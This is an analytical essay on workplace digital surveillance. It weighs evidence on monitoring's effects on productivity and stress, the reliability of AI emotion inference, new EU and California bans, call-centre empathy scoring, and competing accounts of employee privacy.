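An earlier version of Ravid's analysis was more favourable to employers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) used 73 samples with 17,512 people and found a correlation of .11 between monitoring and performance on the main tasks of a job. It found no such benefit for "contextual" performance, such as helping colleagues. The estimate therefore depends somewhat on which studies are included, but even the more favourable one is about as small as the effect on stress.

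An average near zero can also include gains in some workplaces and losses in others. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true effect on performance varies between studies with a standard deviation of .10. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between −.21 and .19. The effect at any one employer could fall anywhere in that range, so the average is a reason to doubt a vendor's general promise of higher output but does not prove that a particular scheme will fail.

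The underlying studies also differ greatly from office screen capture. Of the 32 performance samples, 24 came from laboratories. In one experiment, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and in another they made paper aeroplanes. Many of the field studies took place in call centres, and half of all the studies date from 2009 or earlier. An employer could fairly reply that students who face no prospect of a pay rise or dismissal are a poor test of supervision. The field results are slightly more favourable to monitoring, with a correlation between monitoring and performance of .04, against −.03 in the laboratory, but the interval for the field studies runs from −.03 to .11, which includes zero.

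### Where monitoring paid and where it backfired

The best-known success comes from restaurants. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 restaurants owned by five American firms that adopted Restaurant Guard, a program that searches sales data for signs of theft by staff. Because the restaurants adopted it at different times, the researchers could compare the change in each restaurant after adoption with the change over the same period in restaurants that did not yet have it. This comparison removes the effects of anything that influenced all the restaurants at once, such as a good summer.

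*IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that theft fell and revenue rose by about 7%. Most of the improvement came from staff changing their behaviour, not from firms replacing them. An earlier version of the paper, quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2013), suggests that workers moved their effort from stealing to selling. Honest selling also raised their tips, so they shared in the gain.

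All four premises of the supervision argument are well supported here. Sales records measure output directly, and everyone agrees that stealing from the till is misconduct. But Restaurant Guard used records that the restaurants already kept to charge their customers. It did not capture screens, photograph faces or transcribe speech, so the study is very little evidence for recording content, though it is good evidence for checking transactions.

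Other successes have similar limits. *The Invisible Eye?* reports that call-centre workers had better call quality when their work was electronically assessed more often. This is a correlation, not an experimental result, and call centres are unusually well suited to recording because the conversation is the product. *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work* (Jensen, Lyons and colleagues, 2020) describes a field experiment in Kenya with remote workers whose jobs had several parts, only some of which earned direct pay. When the researchers made the monitor's activity more visible, the workers did better on the parts that earned no direct pay, although neither their contracts nor the monitoring technology had changed. An employer could get this benefit by letting staff know that someone reads their work.

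Monitoring can also encourage the misconduct it is meant to prevent. *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off* (Mellor, 2022) describes research by the management scholar Chase Thiel and colleagues. They surveyed more than 100 employees and found more rule-breaking, including slow work and theft, among those who were monitored. Because employers with unruly staff may monitor more, the survey alone cannot show that monitoring caused the rule-breaking. Thiel's group therefore also ran an experiment in which 200 people did tasks that gave them a chance to cheat. Those told that they would be monitored electronically were more likely to cheat.

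Thiel and colleagues argue that people under surveillance break more rules because they feel less responsible for their actions and so act against their own moral standards more easily. According to their article, as reposted by EQ Consultants, the effect was weaker when people felt that their employer treated them fairly. The meta-analysis by Siegel's group also supports a link between monitoring and rule-breaking, but it is only partly independent evidence because it includes a 2021 paper by Thiel's group.

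These results are compatible with the restaurant study. Restaurant Guard searched for one kind of theft, using data that staff could not easily avoid creating. Monitoring someone's screen all day signals a much broader distrust, yet it misses plenty of misconduct, such as taking office equipment home.

*The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance* (Kala and Lyons, 2025) reports the most relevant recent experiment, which used remote workers on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance jobs. Kala and Lyons randomly varied whether monitoring software stayed on and whether managers justified the decision by the worker's earlier performance. On average, the software had no significant effect on performance.

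The explanation mattered more. Clark reports in *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success* that the researchers first divided the trial's 434 workers into low and high performers. Low performers who had to keep the software on and weren't told why produced about 17% less than those who could turn it off. High performers who could turn it off and weren't told why produced about 17% less than those who stayed under monitoring.

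Taken alone, the result for high performers suggests that the software had been keeping them productive, and Scientific American partly interprets it that way. But productivity did not drop among high performers who were told they had earned freedom from monitoring by working well. Kala and Lyons conclude that workers react badly to decisions they don't understand, which fits both results. The high performers did not see the end of monitoring as much of a reward and said they would rather have more money. The trial covered one job on one platform, where workers may expect monitoring, so the 17% figures may not apply to salaried staff.

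### Why the results differ

The type of task explains part of the pattern. Monitoring worked best when it measured something close to the result the employer wanted, such as a sale or a well-handled call. It worked less well, or its effect could not be judged, when it recorded only signs of effort.

How managers use the data probably matters too. *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust* (Thiel, McClean and colleagues, 2024) found that performance fell and rule-breaking rose when supervisors used monitoring for control rather than for feedback that helps people develop. An older meta-analysis limited to monitoring that gives feedback (Carroll, 2006) found a positive correlation with performance.

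Yet employees do not always welcome feedback from monitoring. In Siegel and colleagues' analysis, systems that gave feedback had a correlation of .05 with performance, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and .27 with stress. Without feedback, the correlation with stress was −.02. Job satisfaction was also lower with feedback. These comparisons use only two to six samples with feedback for each outcome, so the results could easily change. They may differ from Thiel's result because a supervisor can explain how to handle a difficult customer, while a dashboard often shows people only how much they have done.

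In Ravid and colleagues' 2020 analysis, workers with more control over monitoring thought it fairer, with a correlation of .26. This gives some support, where attitudes are concerned, to the common expectation that monitoring works better when workers have a say in its design. The data on control and performance came from only 375 people, and the interval, from −.55 to .69, was too wide to show whether performance rose or fell with control. More invasive monitoring was associated with lower performance across six samples, with a correlation of −.22, although the upper end of the interval was close to zero.

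*An expanded view on electronic monitoring* (Siegel, König and Jörg, 2025) surveyed 391 industrial workers at 29 German companies and found less benefit from participation. Workers who were monitored more reported more stress. That link was not measurably weaker when supervisors involved staff in decisions or when the works council, a body elected by employees, was influential. The purpose that workers thought the monitoring had did not measurably weaken it either. The survey did not measure output. Giving workers a say may still be right for other reasons, but there is no good evidence yet that it makes monitoring productive.

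How people feel about monitoring depends partly on who can see the data. FAU's *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025) describes a study in which 886 people judged imagined workplaces. They expected more anxiety about being evaluated, and accepted monitoring less, when managers had access to the data. This is a problem for employers, because managers need that access to reward or correct employees.

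König told Scientific American that workers may briefly raise their performance but then return to their normal routines as they get used to the monitoring. A month-long pilot could therefore look successful even if monitoring had no lasting effect.

### The memory argument

Haber (2026), in *Everything is Recorded Now*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes a different case for recording. He compares AI to a new employee, who learns how a company really works by attending meetings, not just by being given the customer database. AI, he argues, can attend every meeting without getting bored. He writes that OpenAI already records essentially everything and has AI agents stand in for senior leaders at meetings they cannot attend.

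The argument needs these premises:

1. Much of what a company knows exists only in what people say and do, and not in its documents.
2. AI that has this material can do useful work that it could not do from the documents alone.
3. The company has to record by default to get the material, because nobody can tell in advance which conversation will matter.
4. The gains are greater than the costs, including the cost of people speaking less freely.

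Employees know things that never get written down. A customer's real objection to a product, for example, may come up on a call and never reach the database. Haber accepts that the amount missing varies between companies. He distinguishes "verbal" companies such as Shopify and OpenAI from "written" ones such as Stripe and Anthropic, and says that the written ones already capture most of their context. A company could therefore get much of the benefit of recording by writing more down. But writing takes time that recording doesn't, and it leaves out ideas that people raised and dropped five minutes later.

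It is also plausible that AI does better work with more context. AI notetakers can produce summaries and to-do lists, which Tech Brew's *The always-on-the-record era* names as the benefit for people who record their conversations. The size of the gain from recordings needs evidence, and Haber gives no data on it. He says that the notetaker Granola understands his firm's culture and investments better than almost any other tool it uses. This is one satisfied customer's impression, from a firm that invests in business software and stands to gain if the market grows.

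Trials of generative AI at work do not supply the missing evidence. They typically compare workers encouraged to use AI with workers who have no access to it, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). To test the memory argument, researchers would have to give both groups the same AI but let only one group's version learn from recordings.

The premise that companies must record by default is the weakest. Haber's examples of valuable context are a customer call, a product review and an offhand comment in a leadership meeting, all from meetings that someone could choose to record. His clearest example is Granola, but its users normally choose when it starts transcribing, so its success is evidence for recording chosen meetings. Nothing in the essay requires ambient audio recording in places such as the office kitchen, and webcam photographs would add almost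 nothing to a company's memory.

The productivity argument is stronger for screen capture, because a finished spreadsheet does not show how someone made it. Suppose a payroll clerk who is about to leave records the two-hour monthly payroll run and explains each step. Recording the clerk's screen for the whole month would capture the same two hours plus about 158 others, many of them irrelevant to payroll. A defender of continuous recording can reply that one demonstration leaves out rare cases, such as an employee who moves abroad partway through a tax year. The clerk could turn on the recorder when such a case comes up, but would sometimes forget. Continuous recording would preserve more, but it is unclear whether the extra material is worth much.

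Haber also argues that executives' AI should attend meetings and flag what matters, because executives cannot attend every meeting themselves and withdrawing a bad product costs much more than stopping it early. This is supervision, but it avoids a major weakness of keystroke counts, since a team's decisions in a meeting are direct evidence of what it is going to build. A meeting transcript also shows who objected to the boss's idea. Haber expects companies to exempt sensitive meetings, such as those about legal or personnel matters, and admits that people will game the exemption.

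### What researchers have not tested

The meta-analyses mostly cover older methods, such as counting keystrokes and listening to calls, so they cannot show whether AI that reads every screenshot and transcript would raise output. It might do better because it can look at the content of the work. For example, a manager who learns that an employee spends two hours a day copying figures between systems could fix those systems. It might also do worse, because it is more invasive and makes mistakes that workers find hard to contest.

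Recent research with similar sensors has other aims. In *Understanding Everyday Communication Patterns, Stress, and Productivity in Hybrid Work* (2026), participants wore audio sensors and rated their own productivity from 0 to 100 four times a day. *TrustmeWatcher* (2026) recorded the computer activity of 17 office workers, showed some of them video clips of their day, and asked how they had felt. Both studies relied on self-reports, which may not reflect the value of the work, since a day of answering email can feel more productive than a day spent finding out why an important plan won't work.

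A good trial would randomly assign teams to no recording, recording of chosen meetings, or continuous recording, and give every team the same AI tools. Judges who did not know whether or how a team had been recorded would rate the finished work. The trial would have to last long enough for the novelty to wear off, and researchers would need to measure how much time managers spend on alerts and how many people quit. They should also check whether workers try fewer improvements when someone is watching. Ethan Bernstein's factory experiment suggests they might, because production rose after a curtain hid workers from their managers.

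## The wellbeing argument and the inference of emotions

Some employers and vendors defend monitoring as a way to look after workers. Overloaded people often keep quiet because they don't want to seem weak or they notice the strain late, and monitoring records may show it sooner. Suppose a payroll clerk has worked past ten o'clock on twelve of the last fifteen evenings. A manager who sees this can move a deadline or bring in a second person before the clerk falls ill, without the clerk having to ask.

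The wellbeing argument can be right, but only if the software detects a real problem that the employer would not have found by asking workers, and if help follows. That help must also benefit workers more than the monitoring harms them.

### Workload, health and feelings

Vendors use the word "wellbeing" for products that do different things. Workload statistics count hours, late messages or the minutes between calls. Health prediction uses such records, sometimes with heart rate or sleep data, to estimate whether someone is ill or heading for burnout. Emotion inference uses a person's face or voice to infer what they feel.

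Workload statistics are the most dependable because they measure something simple. The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026) describes advice-line nurses at Kaiser Permanente, California's largest private employer, who used to get around ten minutes after a call to finish their notes or collect themselves. They say they now typically get 30 seconds or less when the lines are busy. An employer could see this in a phone log without recording what the nurses said. It could also know that the obvious remedy is more nurses on the shift and still not want to pay for them.

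According to Government Technology, the Florida company Veriato markets software that analyses workers' emails to "detect signs of dissatisfaction or burnout". This goes further than recording when people work, because inferring burnout from a clerk's late evenings means guessing about their health. A clerk who logs on at ten at night may simply have spent the afternoon with their children.

Emotion inference is common enough in call centres that legislators have noticed it. The California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis of a workplace surveillance bill, mentions the use of Cogito's voice-analysis tool on call-centre workers at the insurers MetLife and Humana.

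### What sensors have measured

Passive sensing means collecting data from wristbands, phones and similar devices without asking the wearer to do anything. Nepal, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Passive Sensing in the Workplace*, reviewed studies of people doing their real jobs, mostly published since 2015. These results are now several years old, but they show how weak the early evidence was:

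| Participants | What the devices recorded | What the model estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing staff | Heart rate and steps | Whether anxiety was above the group's median | 58% correct |
| Hospital staff | Movement between rooms, heart rate, sleep, breathing | Whether mental wellness was good or poor | 58% correct |
| 10 construction workers | Heart rate, skin conductance, skin temperature | Low, medium or high stress | 73% correct |
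| 39 workers at a Japanese company | Skin conductance, skin temperature, movement | The next day's stress, from 0 to 100 | Wrong by 13.5 points on average |

The anxiety model classified roughly eight more nurses in every hundred correctly than a coin toss, which would be right about half the time. The researchers split the nurses at the median, so half counted as anxious however calm the group was, and the model therefore did not detect anxiety in the medical sense. The construction result is better, since guessing among three equally common levels would be right only a third of the time, but it comes from ten people.

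One of the larger studies combined data from wearables, phones, Bluetooth beacons and social media for 757 office workers, which improved predictions of mood, anxiety and sleep by up to 13.9% on one measure of error. That improvement is relative to a weaker model, so readers can infer little from it about how good the predictions were. In another, 50 hospital workers wore audio badges, and the share of time they spent speaking explained some of the variation in their positive feelings. Nepal and colleagues left out studies that used cameras or laptops, which they considered too cumbersome, so their review offers no support for webcam photography or screen capture.

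As with the idleness flags, low accuracy matters more when the problem is rare. Suppose that 100 of a firm's 1,000 employees are in serious distress and that a model correctly classifies 58% of them and 58% of everyone else. It would flag 58 of the 100 and 378 of the other 900, so about 87% of its warnings would be wrong. A manager would do little damage by offering all 436 people a conversation, but a great deal by quietly taking them off important projects.

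Most of these studies checked their models against questionnaires participants filled in. The models were therefore learning to predict answers that an employer could get by asking. The two 2026 studies described earlier, which used audio sensors and records of computer activity, also relied on what workers reported about themselves. People do tire of questionnaires and don't always answer their employer honestly, so sensing might pick up distress that a questionnaire would miss. But someone who hides distress from an employer usually has a reason, and sensing would override that choice.

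### Why an expression or a tone is weak evidence

Software that infers emotions first has to detect a facial movement or vocal quality, such as a frown or a rising pitch, which it can do fairly well. Working out what a frown means is much harder, because the same frown can come from anger, concentration or straining to read small print. People also feel things without showing them. A webcam photograph taken every three minutes makes an expression even harder to interpret, because it leaves out what happened just before.

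Emotions are especially hard to infer at work because many jobs require people to display feelings they do not have. A call-centre agent who sounds cheerful at the end of a bad shift is doing the job well, but software that labels the agent "happy" has measured the displayed emotion rather than how the agent feels.

High accuracy scores do not necessarily solve this problem. Developers often train emotion software on acted clips or on recordings that other people have labelled from how the speaker or subject looks or sounds. A program that scores 90% against such labels usually agrees with the labellers about how people seem, but the labellers may have been wrong about how those people felt.

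Tone of voice can still be evidence of how someone feels. A friend can often hear that something is wrong because they know how you normally sound and what happened to you last week. Software could learn a worker's usual voice too, but a change from it might mean grief, a head cold or a new microphone. A California Assembly committee's analysis described inferring emotions and the other practices covered by its bill as "scientifically questionable", and European Union lawmakers cited the limited reliability of emotion inference as a reason for restricting it.

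### Whether monitoring itself harms wellbeing

Monitored workers report more stress than other workers. The California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* (2026) cites American Psychological Association figures showing that 56% of monitored workers felt stressed at work, compared with 40% of those who weren't monitored. It also cites a review in which 37% of American workers named surveillance as a factor in their worsening mental health. The second figure depends on workers correctly identifying what made them feel worse, which is hard when, for example, a new manager and new monitoring software arrive in the same month.

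The 16-point gap could arise even if monitoring caused no stress. For example, 70% of people in hard jobs and 20% of people in easy ones might feel stressed, whether or not they are monitored. If 72% of monitored workers had hard jobs and only 40% of the others did, then 56% of monitored workers and 40% of the others would feel stressed, matching the survey. The two groups' jobs would have to differ a great deal to explain the whole gap, but job differences could well explain part of it, since call centres are stressful and heavily monitored.

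The national survey by Hertel-Fernandez has the same limit. It surveyed workers only once, so it can link monitoring with wellbeing but cannot show which came first. Stressed workers may also be quicker to notice or suspect monitoring. The survey is stronger evidence about who is exposed to any harm. It found a higher rate of monitoring among Black workers, so if monitoring damages health, that damage is unequal too. California Labor Lab reports that a majority of workers in a national survey supported laws to regulate monitoring.

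Research on call centres is more relevant to the software at issue. The Markup reports on a 2023 survey in four developed countries by Virginia Doellgast of Cornell University and Sean O'Brady of McMaster University, which found that workers whose employers used AI to manage or monitor them had less time between calls and were more likely to feel emotionally drained. Nearly half of respondents said AI tools made their jobs more stressful. These are still only associations, but they suggest that software could harm workers by speeding up the queue and removing the pauses in which they recover.

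Experiments can show causation because they assign monitoring at random. A staggered rollout, like that of the restaurant software, can come close, and following the same people before and after monitoring begins at least shows the order of events. The small average link between monitoring and stress in the meta-analyses described earlier comes from studies with a mix of designs, mostly of older kinds of monitoring. California Labor Lab wants employers to be required to assess mental health before and after they introduce surveillance technology. If some teams started later than others, those assessments would supply much of the missing evidence.

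On present evidence, monitoring probably does some harm to some workers, but nobody has a good estimate of how much of it comes from screen capture or ambient audio transcription. Employers' evidence that monitoring improves wellbeing is weaker still. Sensors can detect a little about stress, but this does not show that an employer's monitoring program left its staff healthier.

### When the helper also decides on pay

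People tell a doctor about their drinking partly because the doctor can't fire them. A manager who receives a burnout warning may want to help, but may also have to decide next month who gets promoted and who loses their job. A high stress score is difficult to forget, and even an honest manager might not notice its influence on those decisions.

Vendors market the products for both uses. Veriato promises, in marketing quoted by Government Technology, to find burnout and to "pinpoint disgruntled workers and possible security risks". In iOCO's promotional article *Turning talk into actionable data* (2026), a Johannesburg reseller recommends a voice-analysis tool for hiring, fraud detection and employee wellbeing. The tool began as an investigation technique in the 1990s. Similarly, the wearables studies that Nepal and colleagues reviewed used heart rate, sleep and phone data to estimate stress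 as well as job performance, rule-breaking and promotion.

An employer can fairly reply that only management can fix an excessive workload. A wristband that prompts the clerk to relax doesn't help if the deadline stays the same, and an employer with a duty to protect its workers' health shouldn't ignore signs that it is failing to do so. This is a good argument for showing managers the hours people work, because managers assign the work, but not for showing them guesses about how people feel.

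Suppose a dashboard shows a payroll clerk's evening hours, missed breaks and a "strain score" based on heart rate, and only the clerk can see it. The clerk can ignore a score that is wrong because of three coffees, and can decide whom to tell if the score is right. But the clerk may be too worn out or too frightened to act, and cannot hire a second clerk. To keep the dashboard private, the system must also prevent an administrator from opening it by changing a setting.

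In the other version, the manager sees all the data. The manager can act sooner, but now has to judge whether a reading reflects stress or coffee. The clerk has a reason to take off the wristband or log out and finish the work on paper, which makes the data worse for everybody. In the German study of imagined workplaces described earlier, people expected more anxiety about being evaluated when managers had access to the data, so a scheme meant to relieve stress could add to it.

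A sensible compromise would give the manager the team's hours and leave the strain score with the clerk, who could choose to show it to an occupational doctor. The manager would still learn that the payroll team is overworked, which is the part a manager can act on. In a team of three, though, even a team average reveals much about each person.

### The bans in Europe and California

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or typing rhythm. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

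The exceptions are narrow. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the Act, general monitoring of stress at work does not qualify, and a system for detecting burnout or depression in employees remains banned. So an employer cannot avoid the ban by calling emotion inference a wellbeing programme. Tiredness and pain count as physical states, not emotions, so the ban does not cover a camera that warns a lorry driver who is nodding off.

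Written words fall outside the European ban because they are not biometric data. An employer that records a meeting may not use AI to infer anger from a worker's tone, but the ban does not stop it from transcribing the speech and searching the transcript for signs of anger. The GDPR would still apply to both.

California followed on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 and other bills on AI at work, as *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reported. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state". It also forbids collecting neural data, meaning measurements of the nervous system. Unlike the European ban, the California ban is not limited to inferences from biometric data, so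 it seems to cover software that infers feelings from emails or transcripts as well as from voices. It is less clear whether it covers inferences about "burnout", which may not count as an emotional state.

The scope of the safety clause is also uncertain. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier draft allowed surveillance for safety only if the tool did not use AI to infer emotions. The final version omits that condition, and under it the law simply does not prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety". An employer might argue that this lets it monitor forklift drivers' voices for anger, although a court could answer that such a reading would permit much of what the law bans.

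Enforcement is also fairly weak. Workers depend mostly on the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to act because the Senate removed their right to sue, as the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records. The penalty is at most $500 for each violation. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* notes that penalties could accumulate by employee, use or incident. Depending on how violations are counted, a call centre with 1,000 agents could face a penalty of $500, or of $500,000 or more. The law takes effect in January 2027.

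### Scoring empathy in a call centre

Nicolle Pillion takes calls for a major hospital from patients with urgent symptoms and helps them book appointments. In CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections*, she says the hospital introduced what she calls emotion recognition software about eight months earlier. She repeatedly gets feedback from it that she lacks empathy, and pop-ups during calls show her how to change how she sounds. She finds this distracting and discriminatory, and worries that it could draw attention away from a patient's emergency symptoms.

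According to The Markup, nurses say Kaiser Permanente began testing a similar tool in summer 2024, which rated empathy and tone in the voices of both nurses and patients. Nurses circulated a petition asking for patient privacy, transparency and respect for their professional judgement. One nurse said the AI "did not understand our job and would grade us wrong all the time". Kaiser says it uses AI with human oversight and patient safety in mind, but declined to answer questions about this tool, including whether patients knew of it.

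The case for scoring tone of voice is stronger for nurses who speak to patients by phone than for most workers. Frightened patients need kindness, and a nurse's voice is part of the care. Supervisors already judge tone from a handful of calls, perhaps unfairly, while software can apply one standard to every call. If the scores were used only for private coaching, a nurse who sounded brisk without knowing it might be glad of the advice.

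Suppose a nurse comes to work hoarse. She speaks quietly and her pitch hardly varies, so software trained on healthy voices may well score her as cold. Trying to sound warmer could strain her throat further. To challenge the score, she might have to tell her employer about an illness that is none of its business. A nurse with a permanent voice disorder would face these problems on every shift. Debru Carthan, a radiologist at Kaiser who sits on a committee about its use of AI, worries that tone detection could also discriminate against nurses from different cultures.

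The score can even reward less care. One Kaiser nurse told The Markup about an elderly woman who had just received a terminal cancer diagnosis and needed someone to talk to. The nurse wanted to comfort her but stopped, fearing that a long, unscripted call would lower her monthly score. Kaiser denies that it uses average call time to assess staff. If the nurse is right about the pressure, a short call in a warm voice would have scored better than the conversation the patient needed.

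These systems also tend to combine coaching with discipline. Isaac Bryan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1883, told KALW that call-centre tools send workers constant nudges and pass data to supervisors for corrective measures (*New bill aims to regulate invasive technology*, 2026). Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that a second law signed on the same day, Senate Bill 947, bars employers from disciplining or dismissing workers solely on the basis of an automated system. The law would not prevent a low automated score from influencing a supervisor who then listens to the call.

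Whether AB 1883 bans empathy scoring depends on what the software does. A program that labels a nurse "irritated" or "indifferent" infers an emotional state, while one that counts interruptions or checks whether the nurse said "I'm sorry to hear that" measures behaviour and is probably legal. The argument that an empathy score measures behaviour, because empathy on the phone is a skill, looks weak if the score depends on how much the nurse seems to care.

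Kaiser's test ended in November 2024, but union representatives heard that managers might bring the program back. Pa Vue, a triage nurse who works nights from home in California's Central Valley, told KQED that she is still concerned about AI software running in the background of her calls (*California's New AI 'Bossware' Laws Are About to Take Effect*, 2026).

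## What privacy means on an employer's device and in working time

A worker may object that recording invades their privacy, and the employer can reply that workers have no privacy to lose on a company laptop during paid hours. Who is right depends partly on what privacy is, which philosophers and courts disagree about.

### Accounts of privacy

On the control account, privacy is what Charles Fried called "the control we have over information about ourselves" (quoted by Shmatikov in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*). A worker therefore loses privacy as soon as a screenshot reaches a server that only the employer controls, even if nobody opens the image. On the rival access account, which Macnish (2018) defends in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, people lose privacy only when somebody sees, hears or reads something private.

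American courts often ask whether a person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy", meaning one that society accepts as reasonable. Adem, Mitchell and Pontious, in *Employee Privacy in the Age of AI Monitoring*, trace the workplace version to *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), in which the Supreme Court made public employees' expectations depend on the "operational realities" of their workplace. Someone with a locked office would have a stronger claim than someone at a shared front desk. This test is a problem for employees because employers can change those realities. Once a firm announces that it will photograph everyone through their webcams, it is hard for employees to expect otherwise.

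Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity starts from the fact that people share personal information all the time without losing privacy. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that information should move according to the norms of the setting in which people share it. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes these norms by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves, such as in confidence.

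Suppose an employee tells her manager about a miscarriage to explain a week's absence. A notetaker transcribes the conversation, and a manager in another department later finds it through a search. The same information has reached a new recipient on different terms. Nissenbaum counts this against the new flow of information, but doesn't treat it as decisive. She also weighs the interests of the people affected, values such as autonomy, and the purposes of the setting. She accepts, for example, that health officials may need patients' data to stop a disease from spreading, even if some patients would rather keep it private.

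Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, objects that the theory is too indeterminate for courts and would favour companies, which can pay for better arguments about which comparison fits. An employer, for example, can compare a home worker's laptop to a desk in an open-plan office, while the worker can compare it to a telephone in the living room.

These accounts give different answers when a home worker willingly agrees to webcam photographs. On the control account, the worker may have lost no privacy, because agreeing was an exercise of control. The worker also has little reasonable expectation of not being photographed. On the access account, the worker loses some privacy whenever a manager looks at a picture of the bedroom, though the loss may be acceptable. Under contextual integrity, the photographs may still violate privacy, because people do not normally send their boss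 pictures of their bedroom.

Solove (2026), in *Against Privacy Essentialism*, thinks it is a mistake to look for a single definition of privacy. He treats privacy as a family of related problems that arise when someone collects, processes or spreads information, or intrudes on a person's life. This approach is practical for recording at work, because a screenshot may be harmless when the software takes it but do a good deal of harm when someone combines it with a thousand others.

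### How harmless fragments add up

Aggregation means combining pieces of information about a person so that together they reveal something new. Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* quotes Solove's 2006 remark that "the whole becomes greater than the parts."

Suppose an employee's screenshots show a calendar with every other Thursday afternoon blocked out, directions to a hospital, and the company's sick-pay policy. Each reveals little by itself, but together they suggest that the employee is having regular treatment, which a manager would normally have to ask about.

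American courts have sometimes recognised a privacy interest in compiled information. According to Solove, the Supreme Court held in 1989 that people have such an interest in compilations of their criminal records, even when the separate records are public. The court saw a "vast difference" between files scattered across courthouses and one computerised summary. In 2018 it applied similar reasoning to long records of people's movements in public.

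AI makes aggregation much easier. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) describes how language models can infer someone's location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation. The research system in *Behavior Latticing* (2026) infers people's motivations from their computer activity, including screenshots.

Brookings' *Databuse* gives the best reply to the aggregation objection. It argues that people knowingly hand over the fragments, often for some benefit and with some understanding that others will combine them. Building a privacy claim out of such material, it says, takes "a feat of intellectual jujitsu". An employer could add that the employee chose to open the hospital map on a work computer.

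But people may know that someone can see each fragment without knowing what all the fragments reveal together. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) makes this point about chatbots, where details from several conversations may combine to reveal things the user does not expect. Nissenbaum argues that the norms for raw data do not automatically apply to inferences from it. She discusses the American retailer Target, which used customers' purchases to work out which of them were pregnant. A shop may know that a customer bought vitamins without being entitled to treat her pregnancy as ordinary purchase data.

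Combining records can also serve a good purpose. An employee who downloads the client list, connects a USB stick and deletes the download log may have an innocent reason for each step, so a security team would have to see the three together to suspect theft. Restricting what employers may infer, for instance about health, therefore makes more sense than objecting to every combination of records.

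### "Our device, our time, and we told you"

Employers argue that they take nothing private because they own the device, pay for the time and have told the worker about the recording. Each of these reasons has some force.

An employer that owns a laptop has good reasons to inspect it. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) lists protecting sensitive assets and meeting legal obligations among the reasons for monitoring, and an employer can hardly do either without access to its own machines. American federal law restricts the interception of communications, but Adem and colleagues say it has broad exceptions for devices and systems that employers own.

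Owning a device does not entitle an employer to read everything on it. In *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency*, New Jersey's highest court held that an employee could reasonably expect privacy in emails to her lawyer even though she had used a company laptop. The company's monitoring policy was ambiguous, and the court did not treat the company's ownership of the laptop as decisive.

The employer can answer that Stengart could have used her own computer, and that a clearer policy would have warned her to. This is a good answer for online shopping, but a weaker one for things employees have to do at work, such as asking the personnel department for time off for chemotherapy through the company's system. It also does little to justify photographs of a bedroom, which the employer does not own.

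Sometimes the employer owns the building as well as the device. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) interviewed British domestic workers whose employers had cameras and other smart devices at home. The workers mostly described themselves as bystanders with little or no control over their privacy. Many saw benefits in the cameras, but one wanted a "privacy zone or break area" where devices would not be allowed without workers' consent.

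An employer who pays for eight hours' work may check that the work gets done, but payment alone does not settle what the employer may record. Employers also pay for the minutes that workers spend in the toilet, and hardly anyone thinks this entitles them to put a camera there. An employer can rightly reply that nudity makes toilets a special case, but the employer then accepts that something besides payment matters, and a telephone call from a doctor might be another special case. The premise about paid time also fails when the software keeps recording through an unpaid lunch break or after the worker has finished for the day.

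Notice helps workers more than the other two premises do, because people who know they are being recorded can keep some private matters out of the recording. Notice also matters in law. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a public employer's review of text messages on pagers it had issued, because the search had a legitimate work purpose and the employer's policies had warned staff about monitoring.

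If notice were enough, an employer could remove any privacy simply by announcing it. Nissenbaum criticises this approach, which treats privacy as respected once people have received notice and a choice, whatever the practice involves. Notice should still be required, and it should be precise, because without clear notice nobody would know what monitoring to expect. Workers learn far more from "We take a screenshot every five minutes and delete it after thirty days" than from "we may monitor company systems". But even precise notice informs only those who receive it, and whether they can realistically refuse is a separate question about consent.

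The conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true. An employer that owned the laptop, paid for the time and gave clear warning would still learn something private if it read a worker's message to a therapist. At most, the premises could show that the employer was entitled to learn it. That is a stronger argument, but the employer then has to justify collecting the information, and European law requires it to show that the monitoring is proportionate.

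### Hard examples

A screenshot that captures a worker's bank balance seems easy for the employer to defend, since the worker could have checked it on a phone. A screenshot that captures a text from the worker's sister about her biopsy is harder to defend, because the worker didn't choose when the text would appear and the image also exposes the sister. Under contextual integrity, both screenshots are suspect because banks and relatives don't normally send such information to an employer.

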